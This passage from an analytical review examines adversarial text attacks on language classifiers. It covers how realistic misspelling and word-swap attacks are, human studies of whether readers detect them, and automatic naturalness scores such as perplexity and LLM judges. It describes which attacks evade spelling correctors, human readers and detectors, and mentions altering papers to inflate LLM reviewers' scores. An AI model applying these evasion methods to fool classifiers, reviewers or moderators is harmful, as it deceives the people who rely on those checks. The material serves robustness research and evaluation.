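A different problem with visible changes is whether anyone would really write them. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish natural misspellings, found in real texts, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. They call a misspelling hybrid if a program takes it from a list of real errors and puts it into a correct sentence. The boundary between natural and synthetic isn't sharp, since a person might well make an error that a program generated. People also misspell on purpose, for emphasis or to get past a filter. Readers cope with misspellings easily and sometimes don't notice them.

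Le and colleagues altered a set of offensive words with each of several attacks and counted how many of the altered forms people had used in real comments. On the discussion site Reddit, a form counted only if at least 50 different people had written it.

| Attack | Forms found on Reddit | Forms found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (imitates typing errors) | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
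| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO is an attack that draws on more than 600,000 altered words collected from 18 million sentences. It finds variants of a word by looking for spellings that sound the same and are within a small edit distance, such as "republikan" for "republican".

The Reddit figures are based on only five offensive words, which gave VIPER and DeepWordBug 31 forms each. All of ANTHRO's forms came from human writing, yet 44 per cent of them did not appear in 34 million news comments, so a form's absence from even a very large collection of comments is weak evidence that nobody writes it. Still, the gap between ANTHRO's 55.7 per cent and TextBugger's 7.1 per cent is wide enough to suggest that most of TextBugger's errors are rare or unknown in practice.

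The difference also affects how well defences work. Le and colleagues cleaned the attacked comments by removing accents and replacing look-alike characters, which cut DeepWordBug's average success rate from about 51 to 4 per cent. TextBugger and ANTHRO both still succeeded about 81 per cent of the time. Adding a spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's rate to 66.3 per cent and ANTHRO's only to 73.7. Correctors rely largely on lists of common errors and on small edit distances, and a writer can evade both by repeating a letter, as in "dirrrty". A model may therefore resist mechanical noise because of a cleaning step that does little against the alterations people write.

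Tests of newer models have moved towards realistic errors. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected 9,370 English typos from Wikipedia's revision history and inserted them into test sentences. These are hybrid errors in Sperduti and Moreo's terms, because people made them but a program chose at random where to put them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generated typos from keyboard layouts and typing habits, and had people judge whether they looked realistic. It tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Both large and small models lost performance, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not help.

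*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4 as approaching human resilience to misspellings. Zhu and colleagues measured losses for the much newer GPT-5.4 that fit poorly with that description. However, the tasks differed, and the typos in Zhu's tests also damaged numbers, which human readers find hard to restore too. Testers also cannot assume that two kinds of error are interchangeable just because they produce similar scores. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares realistic and artificial errors in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, points out that two kinds can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the model.

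A character-level test of a current model should thus match its errors to the question. Let ℓ(e) be the accuracy a model loses to error e, and q(e) the share of people's errors that are of that type. The loss that ordinary users would meet is

Σ q(e) ℓ(e)

whereas an attacker looks for the largest ℓ(e). Collections of real misspellings can supply q(e), provided that they record how often each error occurs. Without those frequencies, a test that gives every typo equal weight measures the loss for a population of typists who may not exist.

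## What readers notice: human studies of altered text

Researchers have also asked readers whether they notice anything wrong with altered text when they can't see the original, because counting edits or comparing images of characters can't settle this. Suspiciousness is how strongly readers believe that a computer altered a text, and detectability is the share of altered words that they pick out. The papers that introduced the attacks contain little evidence on either. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 of them and found that three used no human judges and only two reported more than six.

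### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. They used three sets of English reviews and kept altered texts of up to 50 words. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through a paid survey site and the rest through universities and social media. All participants read in the questionnaire that a computer-altered text was one in which a program had replaced some words with others.

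In the first part, each reader saw ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same text. Readers labelled each text positive or negative, answered a question about its grammar, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who answered "computer-altered" also marked the words they suspected. In the second part, readers saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and picked that many words as the changed ones. In the third part, they saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the changes had introduced errors or lost the meaning.

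| Texts | Right label (%) | Called altered (%) | Altered words found, number known (%) | Clarity (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 2.88 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 2.34 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 2.40 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 2.26 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 3.06 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 2.72 |
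| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 2.71 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 2.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86 | 60.33 | 52.38 | 2.60 |
| Originals | 88.78 | 21.43 | – | 3.44 |

Readers mislabelled 28.14 per cent of the altered texts, but they also mislabelled 11.22 per cent of the originals, so some of their errors on the altered texts must be ordinary mistakes. If every alteration either preserves or reverses the sentiment, and readers make mistakes equally often in both cases, the attacks changed the correct label of about 22 per cent of the texts.

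Readers recovered the original label of texts altered by BAE and CLARE little more often than chance, but they suspected these texts of being altered less often than those from most other attacks. This is to be expected, since both attacks use a masked language model, which can replace "good" with "bad" without making a sentence odd. With TextFooler and Kuleshov, readers nearly always recovered the label but suspected more than 60 per cent of the texts. The faster genetic attack did well on both measures, but the comparison favours it because it and IGA change at most 20 per cent of the words, while the sample included texts from the other attacks with up to 40 per cent changed.

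*Finding the altered words.* Readers found 45.28 per cent of the altered words when they did not know how many there were, and 52.38 per cent when they did, in the second part of the questionnaire. The two figures come from different texts, and the lower one covers only texts that the reader had already called altered. The attack altered about 23 per cent of the words in the second part, judging by the published counts of texts in each size band. Picking that many words at random would find about 23 per cent of the altered ones on average, so readers found a little more than twice as many as they would have by chance. When readers did not know the number, they could score 100 per cent by marking every word, because the measure ignores unaltered words marked by mistake.

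The less clear readers found an altered text, the more often they judged it computer-altered. They did so for 86.8 per cent of the texts with the lowest clarity rating, 75.7 and 56.7 per cent of those with the two middle ratings, and 25.5 per cent of those they rated very clear. The last figure is only slightly above the 21.43 per cent for all originals, but very clear originals would be a fairer comparison, and they presumably drew less suspicion. Readers rated each text's clarity just before judging whether a computer had altered it, so one answer may have influenced the other.

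Readers were more suspicious of a text and found it less clear when the attack had changed more of its words. The share of altered words they found did not change significantly. Neither did the share of texts they labelled correctly, perhaps because one word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

The overall suspicion rate therefore depends on the sizes of change that the researchers chose. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts from eight size bands, as evenly as the supply allowed, and in half of the judgements in the first part of the survey, more than a quarter of the words had changed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, which did not select texts by size of change, TextFooler altered 14.7 per cent of the words in single review sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of sizes in real attacks may differ from theirs. Readers would probably suspect a smaller share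 of TextFooler's ordinary output than the 61.5 per cent found in the survey.

*Grammar.* The published result may be the reverse of what readers reported. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that readers judged 44.6 per cent of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors to be computer-altered, compared with 73.0 per cent of those in which they saw none. They conclude that visible errors do not explain suspicion, which could be because people also make grammatical mistakes. However, the questionnaire printed in the paper asks "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so the 44.6 per cent may describe texts for which readers answered "yes" because they saw no errors.

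Two other results support this second reading. When readers saw texts alone, BERT-Attack had the lowest rate of reported errors (23.7 per cent) and CLARE the highest (53.8 per cent). When they saw the originals too, BERT-Attack had the highest rate of added errors (55.4 per cent) and CLARE the lowest (16.4 per cent). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is −0.91, which is much easier to explain if the first rate counts correct texts instead of errors. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, when we would expect them to report more. Until someone checks the raw answers, the survey is poor evidence that grammar errors make a text look human.

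### Ratings instead of a yes or no

A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a slightly odd sentence from an absurd one. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) gives the example of a review praising a film "graced with the kind of social texture and realism" that American teen comedies lack. One attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which could easily be a typing error, unlike TextFooler's version, "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike".

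Online workers gave 3,715 ratings on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), with 3 for uncertain. The texts were single sentences from film reviews, either in their original form or altered by one of four attacks on BERT. Four fifths of the sentences were altered, but the workers did not know this proportion. Most sentences received one rating, but 315 received three, and the paper's totals use the median of the three.

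| Sentences | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17.1 |
| All altered | 2.42 | 27.0 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21.6 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21.2 |
| Misspellings (Pruthi and colleagues) | 2.55 | 30.0 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35.3 |

On average, readers rated every kind of text as probably written by a human. Their ratings of text altered by the genetic attack and by TextFooler did not differ significantly from their ratings of the originals, though the differences were close to significant.

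All three workers gave the same rating to only 43 of the 315 sentences. Ratings drawn at random in the same overall proportions would have matched on about 25, so the workers shared some sense of what looks suspicious, but not much. On 23 sentences, one worker was very confident that a human wrote the sentence and another was very confident that a computer did. The workers disagreed most about BAE's sentences and least about the originals.

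To check whether careless online workers caused the disagreement, Tonni et al. also asked three colleagues, all native English speakers who did not know the study's purpose, to rate 75 sentences. All three agreed on four of them. Their average distance from the median rating was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the online workers, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.33. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the task. A single rating is weak evidence about a particular sentence, but averages over hundreds of sentences are still informative.

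### Suspicion rates and the ability to tell texts apart

Readers in the first study suspected 60 per cent of the altered texts. In the second study the figure was 27 per cent, if ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion. Tonni and colleagues consider 27 per cent implausibly low and prefer to count ratings of 2 and above, which gives 71 per cent, much closer to the first study's rate. But this rule also counts 61 per cent of the originals as suspicious, compared with only 21 per cent in the first study. A suspicion rate means little without the rate for originals, because a reader who calls every text altered will reach 100 per cent.

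Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why this is needed using experiments in which people watch for rare events. If observers report fewer events as time passes, the detection rate alone cannot show whether they are seeing less well or have become more reluctant to respond.

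Applied to altered text, the theory supposes that every text gives a reader some amount of evidence of tampering, such as a word that does not fit. Altered texts give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, because genuine reviewers write strange sentences too. The simplest version assumes that both amounts follow bell curves of equal width. The reader sets a threshold, called the criterion, and calls a text altered if its evidence exceeds it. The hit rate H is the share of altered texts above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of originals above it. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the discriminability:

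d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.16) = −1. Suppose one reader suspects 84 per cent of altered texts and 50 per cent of originals, and another suspects 50 per cent of altered texts and 16 per cent of originals. Both have a d′ of 1, and their rates differ only because the second reader has a stricter criterion. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell altered texts from originals. If half the texts are altered and the criterion is halfway between the curves, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84 per cent.

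Neither paper reports d′, but it can be worked out from their published rates and counts:

| Study and what counts as suspicion | Altered texts, H (%) | Originals, F (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378-reader survey: "computer-altered" | 60.3 | 21.4 | 1.05 |
| Five-point ratings: 5 only | 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| Five-point ratings: 4 or 5 | 27.0 | 17.1 | 0.34 |
| Five-point ratings: 3 to 5 | 35.9 | 23.5 | 0.36 |
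| Five-point ratings: 2 to 5 | 70.6 | 61.2 | 0.26 |

Depending on the cut-off, the same ratings give a suspicion rate from 9 to 71 per cent, while d′ stays between 0.26 and 0.49. If the curves had equal width, d′ would be the same at every cut-off, so the model fits only roughly. But every value is less than half of the 1.05 in the first survey. Chance in the choice of texts shifts each study's d′ by about 0.1 either way, or somewhat more because each reader judged several texts, which is far too little to explain the gap. The lowest d′ occurs at the cut-off that gives the 71 per cent suspicion rate, which had made the two studies seem to agree.

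### Why one group of readers did so much better

Three of the attacks appear in both studies. The table gives d′ for each of the three, counting ratings of 4 and 5 in the second study as suspicion.

| Attack | 378-reader survey | Five-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Genetic attack | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| TextFooler | 1.08 | 0.15 |

The choice of attacks therefore explains little of the gap. The size of the changes could account for part of it, since Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts. But in their sample from the genetic attack, no text had more than 20 per cent of its words changed, and readers still told altered texts from originals far better than the workers in the other study did.

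The sentences themselves do not explain the difference either. Morris and colleagues took theirs from the same collection of film reviews as Tonni and colleagues, and asked people to sort the real sentences from TextFooler's versions. The hit rate of 57 per cent and false-alarm rate of 19 per cent give a d′ of 1.05, the same as in the large survey.

The remaining differences are in the readers and their tasks. The workers who gave ratings judged batches of 53 sentences, including three attention checks, for 13 US cents each. The readers in the survey judged ten texts in the comparable part and had to work out the sentiment, grammar and meaning of each one before deciding about it, which would draw attention to a word that did not fit. They also knew that the program replaced words, while the workers had to look out for changed characters as well. Fatigue may also matter. *Can Humans Tell?*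 (2026), which collected 2,318 judgements of news articles, reports that fatigue limited how long people could keep detecting machine-written text.

The rating scale may also contribute, because people differ in what they mean by "probably", so the same rating can stand for different amounts of evidence. Pooling readers with different criteria makes d′ lower than it is for a typical reader. But pooling affects yes-or-no answers too, and neither study varied one feature of the task at a time. Most likely, people can see many of these alterations when they read carefully and often miss them when they read quickly, but testing this would require an experiment.

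### Searching whole papers for alterations

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied scientific papers rather than single sentences. They altered papers to raise the scores given by language models acting as reviewers, then tested whether 31 master's and doctoral students with a background in deep learning would notice. The students were first asked which of two papers had been altered. They then saw one altered paper, learned what kind of attack had been used on it, and looked for the altered paragraph. In both tasks they could answer that they could not tell.

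For several attacks, the published shares of right answers and of "can't tell" answers add up to more than 100 per cent, so the accuracy must leave out the people who could not tell. All the percentages fit 29 responses to each question, which would give these counts:

| Attack | Chose the right paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 8 of 13 | 16 | 24 of 25 | 4 |
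| PuncAttack (stray punctuation) | 15 of 17 | 12 | 18 of 26 | 3 |
| TextFooler | 10 of 16 | 13 | 7 of 27 | 2 |
| BERT-Attack | 4 of 8 | 21 | 2 of 26 | 3 |
| StyleAdv (biblical style) | 16 of 22 | 7 | 4 of 19 | 10 |

Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest method because accuracy was at chance level, 50 per cent. On this reconstruction, that figure comes from eight people. The 21 who could not tell and the 24 who picked the wrong paragraph are better evidence for the same conclusion. Substituted synonyms can be hard to catch in a technical paper. In Lin and colleagues' example, "implicit relation discovery" becomes "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the meaning of a technical term, so the students may have missed a change that an author would consider serious.

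The misspellings show that readers can notice an error without suspecting tampering. When students had to choose between two papers, more than half could not tell which one contained words such as "conjufraction". Once they knew to look for misspellings, nearly all found the right paragraph. Anyone who looks for a typo in a long paper can see it, but authors make typos too, so a typo alone does not show that a paper was altered.

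These percentages are not comparable with those from the studies of single texts, because choosing between two texts is easier than judging one. The reader can pick whichever seems odder, without having to decide how odd a text must seem to count as altered. In theory, a reader with a d′ of 1.05 chooses correctly in 77 per cent of pairs but judges at most 70 per cent of single texts correctly.

People are much worse at detecting text that a language model wrote from scratch. *Can Humans Tell?* found that readers could not distinguish news articles by six families of models from human writing. Word-swapping attacks leave words that fit poorly in their sentences, which a fluent model avoids. Asking people whether a computer altered a text therefore measures how clumsy the alteration was, and readers might hardly suspect a newer attack in which a language model rewrites whole sentences. Tonni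 and colleagues are more cautious, because readers still found the output of an earlier paraphrasing attack less grammatical than human writing.

### Choosing the comparison texts, the readers and the mix

Unaltered text is one baseline, because it shows how suspicious readers are of ordinary writing. Text altered by people is another. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to change a classifier's label for film reviews by replacing single words, while preserving the sentiment and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response after every change, and succeeded on 48.8 per cent of 170 reviews. Other people then rated the naturalness of the workers' altered reviews, and of reviews altered by four automated attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

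Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, the workers' swaps lowered average naturalness by 0.50 points, TextFooler's by 0.67 and BAE's by 0.20. None of the four attacks differed significantly from the workers on this measure. Naturalness fell as the share of swapped words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. Much of the oddness may therefore come from changing a text one word at a time, whether a person or a program does it. A tester who compared the program's texts only with the originals would attribute all of the oddness to the program. The workers were a poor baseline in one respect, because only 58 per cent of their successful examples kept their sentiment, compared with 93 per cent of TextFooler's. They had often fooled the classifier by changing what the review said.

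Results from short texts may overstate how often attacks on long ones change the label. Mozes and colleagues used whole reviews, and 82 per cent of BAE's successful examples kept their sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and readers labelled BAE's texts correctly only 55.4 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from averaging several ratings per review, which cancels individual mistakes, but a long review also repeats its opinion often enough to survive a bad word swap.

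With a five-point scale, the researcher must decide whether "uncertain" counts as suspicion. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a study of fraudulent emails, avoided this problem by offering four options, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and counting the upper two as suspicion. Collecting many yes-or-no answers about the same text also produces a graded score. In the data of Morris and colleagues, one of ten judges suspected a sentence about a film's "paper thin supporting characters", and seven suspected the version with "paper lean favours qualities". Five of ten suspected a genuine sentence about a "formula family tearjerker", and five suspected its altered version. Researchers need the original's score to see that the attack added no suspicion in that case.

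In the 378-reader survey, readers with professional English suspected 64.6 per cent of the altered texts, native speakers 57.0 per cent and people with limited working English 54.8 per cent. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this to mean that the professional group was more accurate, but they do not report how often each group suspected the originals, so that group may just have been more suspicious of every text. For example, if native speakers suspected 18 per cent of the originals and the professional group 24 per cent, both would be about equally good at telling altered texts from originals (a d′ of about 1.1). When readers knew how many words had been altered, native speakers found slightly more of them (53.8 per cent) than the professional group (52.5 per cent) or the limited group (48.6 per cent).

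A few skilled readers can also go unnoticed in an average. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and for this reason calculated d′ for each participant. Since z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, the calculation adds 0.5 to each person's hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. With only five altered and five original texts per reader, as in the 378-reader survey, a perfect reader would have a d′ of 2.77, and one missed alteration would lower it to 2.06. Each reader would have to judge many more texts for the scores to be reliable, and might tire.

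To measure what readers notice, a study must also have them judge the texts without help. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) had three annotators label 120 texts after seeing the verdict of a program that detects attacks. By majority vote, they agreed with the program on 67 per cent of the texts altered by PWWS and 87 per cent of the unaltered ones. Because the annotators knew the program's verdict, these figures do not show what they would have noticed by themselves.

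Tonni and colleagues repeated their study on a smaller scale and told the workers, truthfully, that most of the sentences were altered. The mean rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals, so warned readers were as suspicious of the originals as unwarned readers had been of the altered sentences. The ranking of the attacks did not change, and Tonni and colleagues conclude that the instruction made little difference. That seems right for the ranking but not for the suspicion rate, since the share of sentences rated 4 or 5 rose from 17 to 26 per cent for originals and from 27 to 31 per cent for altered sentences. The d′ fell from 0.34 to 0.16, but with only 151 ratings of originals, the drop could be chance.

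In theory, telling judges how common altered texts are should shift their criterion but not change d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) relied on this prediction in an experiment in which language models acted as judges and were told that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would put the odds that a given text came from an AI 16 times higher when told 80 per cent than when told 20 per cent.

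Most experiments use a far higher proportion of altered texts than people meet in daily life. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another study of fraudulent emails, lists the artificial conditions it shares with many others: equal numbers of real and fake items, participants who know the aim, and unlimited time. The first two tend to raise suspicion, and the third improves decisions. Suppose one review in 100 on a website is altered, and its moderators suspect altered and genuine reviews at the rates in the 378-reader survey. They would flag about 22 of every 100 reviews, and only one flagged review in 36 would be altered. Moderators could not work like that for long, so they would set a stricter criterion and miss many of the alterations that readers caught in the survey.

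## Scoring naturalness automatically

Readers cannot rate every edit an attack generates, so researchers also estimate naturalness automatically. The most common measure is perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is under a language model.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose a text has T tokens, w₁ to w_T, and p(w_t | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The definition, as Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, write it, is

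perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | earlier tokens))

Calculating the perplexity of a text with T tokens means multiplying the tokens' probabilities, dividing 1 by the product, and taking the T-th root. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give a product of 0.001, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. Replacing the middle token with one that has a probability of 0.0001 lowers the product to 0.000001 and raises the perplexity to 100.

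A text of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, also has a perplexity of 10. If one token's probability falls to 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to about 12.6, because the thousandfold drop is averaged over 30 tokens instead of three. Both calculations hold the other probabilities fixed. In practice, an odd word often makes the words after it harder to predict, so the perplexity may rise more.

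Readers do not average in this way, since one absurd word in a long review can make them suspicious. A tester can instead look at the least probable token. The replacement, with a probability of 0.0001, then stands out equally clearly in both examples. A compromise is to compute the perplexity of every run of, say, five neighbouring tokens and take the highest. In the 30-token text, the replacement raises this windowed score from 10 to about 40. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) include both whole-text and windowed perplexity among their filters for tampered text, rejecting any text that scores above a threshold. However, a surname or an unusual but well-chosen word can also produce a high maximum, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. A threshold that suits single sentences may therefore reject many ordinary long reviews.

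### Scoring model, domain and length

Whole-text perplexity also depends on length, but in the opposite direction. A model has little context for the first few words, so short texts tend to score higher even when unaltered. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, TextFooler's output had an average perplexity of 132 on film reviews of up to 100 words, 408 on single sentences from film reviews, and 360 on news stories. TextFooler also changed a larger share of the words in the single sentences, so these averages don't separate the effect of length from that of the attack.

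The same attack on the same kind of text can get very different perplexity scores. *LBA* also reports TextFooler's perplexity when attacking BERT on single review sentences, but gives 196 instead of 408. Both papers used GPT-2 to compute the scores, and in both TextFooler changed just under 15 per cent of the words. The gap may come from the size of GPT-2, the preparation of the text, the choice of reviews or the averaging, since a few extreme sentences can greatly raise a mean. Neither comparison lists the perplexity of the original sentences, so neither shows how much the attack raised it.

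Dividing by the original's score removes some of these differences. Zhao and colleagues do this in a method for protecting published text, which rewrites it so that a language model trained on it without permission learns little. They score a batch of rewritten texts as

naturalness = average of min(1, perplexity of original / perplexity of altered text)

and penalise batches that score below a chosen minimum. In the examples above, the 30-token text would score 0.79 and the three-token text 0.10. The cap of 1 prevents an unusually predictable rewrite from making up for a clumsy one.

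However, the method rewrites only the prompt, while the score covers the prompt and its response together, so a long response can raise the score of a badly mangled prompt. Suppose a 10-token prompt precedes a 90-token response, every token initially has a probability of 0.1, and the rewriting makes each prompt token 100 times less probable without affecting the response. The prompt alone would score 0.01, but the two together would score 0.63.

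### Low perplexity means predictable

A more basic objection is that perplexity measures predictability, not quality. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) demonstrates this with programs that produce nonsense. One of them lists the 64 most common tokens in a collection of news text and repeats that list over and over. GPT-2 gave this output a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real sentences from the collection. Presumably the model could predict the list once it had begun to repeat.

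They also explain why the score rewards this. Let G be the distribution of the texts under test, R the distribution that the scoring model expects, and L the number of tokens in each text. The logarithm of the perplexity, averaged over the texts, is then

(H(G) + D(G‖R)) / L

where H(G) measures how varied the texts are and D(G‖R) how far they depart from what the scoring model expects. A low score can come from texts that match the model's expectations better or simply from texts that are more alike. The lowest possible score belongs to a program that always produces the single most probable text. A program that imitated the scoring model perfectly would do worse.

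Franca and Tong studied models that write from scratch, but the argument also applies to altered reviews. An attack that replaces a reviewer's unusual adjective with a common one may lower the perplexity below the original's, even though the reviewer's own word was by definition natural. Changing "the food was good" to "the food was bad" hardly affects perplexity, so low perplexity does not show that the meaning survived.

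Human ratings do not always follow perplexity. Liu and colleagues had five volunteers rate altered review sentences from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). Sentences from PSO, an attack that swaps words using a swarm-based search, had a perplexity of 574, while those from GADe, a genetic attack, had 433. Yet the volunteers gave PSO's sentences 3.18 on average and GADe's 2.96. The difference in ratings is small, but it does not support treating GADe's sentences as more natural because their perplexity is much lower.

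### Grammar checkers

In that comparison, results from LanguageTool, a grammar checker that looks for violations of a fixed set of rules, matched the volunteers' judgments. PSO increased the number of detected errors by 1.2 per cent and GADe by 4.9 per cent. Measuring the increase over the original text is fairer than counting errors in the altered text alone, because the original reviews also contain errors.

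A checker of this kind finds grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee", but not badly chosen words. An attack that replaces one adjective with another, as in "Gargantuan character interaction", will usually pass.

In the 378-reader survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that LanguageTool found errors in 17.7 per cent of the altered texts, while readers reported added errors in 40.6 per cent. They conclude that automatic checks cannot replace human judgement of grammar. LanguageTool's figure is the share of altered texts with any error, including the original writer's, whereas readers compared each altered text with its original and reported only new errors. Counting only new errors could not have raised LanguageTool's figure, so a like-for-like comparison on the same texts would show a gap at least as wide. Some of the gap probably arises because readers count a poorly fitting word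 as a grammar error and a rule-based program does not.

LanguageTool found more errors as the attacks changed more words, while readers who saw only the altered texts seemed to report fewer. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as a second sign that the checker and the readers disagree. But the wording of the question readers were asked about errors suggests that its published answers are reversed. If they are, readers also reported more errors as more words changed.

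### Programs that detect altered text

Another approach is to train a classifier on altered and original texts, then score a new text by the estimated probability that it was altered. Such detectors can work well, but they don't measure how natural a text seems to readers. In one of Morris and colleagues' pairs, an attack changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular". One judge in ten suspected the original, and the same proportion suspected the altered version. A perfect measure of naturalness would therefore score the two alike, even though a perfect detector would flag the altered one.

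Detectors may also use evidence that readers don't have, such as how the attacked classifier represents a text internally. Tonni and colleagues describe two detectors that do this. One finds the training examples that most influenced the classifier's decision and measures how close they are to the text. The other estimates, at each layer, how many independent directions neighbouring texts vary in. Either could in principle detect a synonym swap in a sentence that reads naturally.

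### Language models as judges of fluency

A large language model can rate a sentence directly, but the rating depends on the instructions. Tonni and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to score suspiciousness from 1 ("no computer alterations") to 5 ("certainly computer-altered") and to give a reason. They told the model that people also make spelling mistakes, and gave it three scored examples. One was "a cliched and surface cautionary tale", which scored 5 because "surface" had replaced "shallow" and didn't make sense there.

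GPT-4 made errors in both directions. It gave a 4 to a genuine review that predicted most viewers would be "yawning with admiration", because people do not usually yawn at what they admire. It gave a 1 to a sentence in which TextFooler had replaced "evocative" with "plaintive" and "hypnotic" with "melodious". The second score is wrong because the sentence had been altered, though a reader might well have given the same one. Tonni and colleagues concluded from the overall distribution of its scores that GPT-4 was better at detecting alterations than at predicting how suspicious people would be.

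A lenient rubric can raise every score. *SilentStriker* (2025), which rates the output of damaged language models rather than altered input, asks a GPT model to score naturalness from 0 to 100 and to be "as generous as possible". A text with clear grammatical errors, or even no meaning, can still earn 60 to 80 if some of its words are recognisable, so most word-swapping attacks would score well. The rubric also leaves some ranges undefined, such as scores between 80 and 90.

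*The fully understood rate.* *LBA*, published in July 2026, had GPT-4o judge whether it could fully understand each altered text. The fully understood rate is

number of altered texts that GPT-4o judged "fully understood" / number of altered texts

This is separate from the consistency rate, the share of altered texts that GPT-4o assigned the original text's correct label. The paper treats a "fully understood" verdict as a sign that a text is coherent and fluent and that its changes would be harder for readers to detect. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT with the smallest of three query budgets, along with GPT-2's perplexity for LBA's texts.

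| Texts | LBA: perplexity | LBA: fully understood (%) | Four other attacks: fully understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single film-review sentences | 209 | 38.0 | 28.4 to 34.5 |
| News stories | 293 | 15.5 | 9.7 to 13.7 |
| Business reviews | 105 | 32.4 | 15.6 to 26.0 |
| Long film reviews | 90 | 68.0 | 32.2 to 49.8 |

LBA did best on all four kinds of text. With at most 500 texts per attack, LBA's lead of about 4 points on single sentences could be due to chance, but its lead of 18 points on long film reviews could not.

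The rates are hard to interpret because *LBA* does not give the share of unaltered text rated fully understood. GPT-4o rated only 15.5 per cent of LBA's altered news stories as fully understood, yet it identified the correct topic of 87.4 per cent of them. The attack may have garbled the details, or GPT-4o may be so strict that many of the original stories would also have fallen short. Understanding is also a doubtful measure of fluency, since readers can understand misspellings such as "beuatiful".

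Within each kind of text, attacks whose output had lower perplexity generally had higher fully understood rates. This pattern did not hold across kinds of text. LBA's business reviews had half the perplexity of its single review sentences but a lower fully understood rate. Perplexity therefore seems more useful for comparing attacks on the same texts than for comparing datasets.

*LBA* cites earlier studies in which GPT-4o's evaluations correlated well with human judgement. Its own ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of the altered reviews but did not rate their fluency, so their labels could not confirm the fully understood rate.

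*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) compared automatic naturalness scores with human ones for program code in which an attack had renamed the variables. It reports that both GPT-4 and a smaller model trained for the purpose passed a consistency check with human evaluators because a Mann–Whitney test gave p-values below 0.05. That test checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. A small p-value normally indicates that it does, which would mean that the models' scores differed from the human ones. A large p-value would not have proved agreement either, because two judges can use the same range of scores and still disagree about every item. The paper also correlates the smaller model's scores with the human ones, which is a more suitable check.

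A tester can find some faults in a judge without collecting human ratings. *YESciEval* (2025), which studies the grading of answers to scientific questions, deliberately broke the syntax of answers to ensure that their quality was low. A small judge, Llama 8B, still scored them too generously, whether the damage was subtle or extreme. A judge that fails such a test cannot be trusted to detect a single misplaced synonym, which is much harder to spot than broken syntax, so even a judge that passes might miss it.

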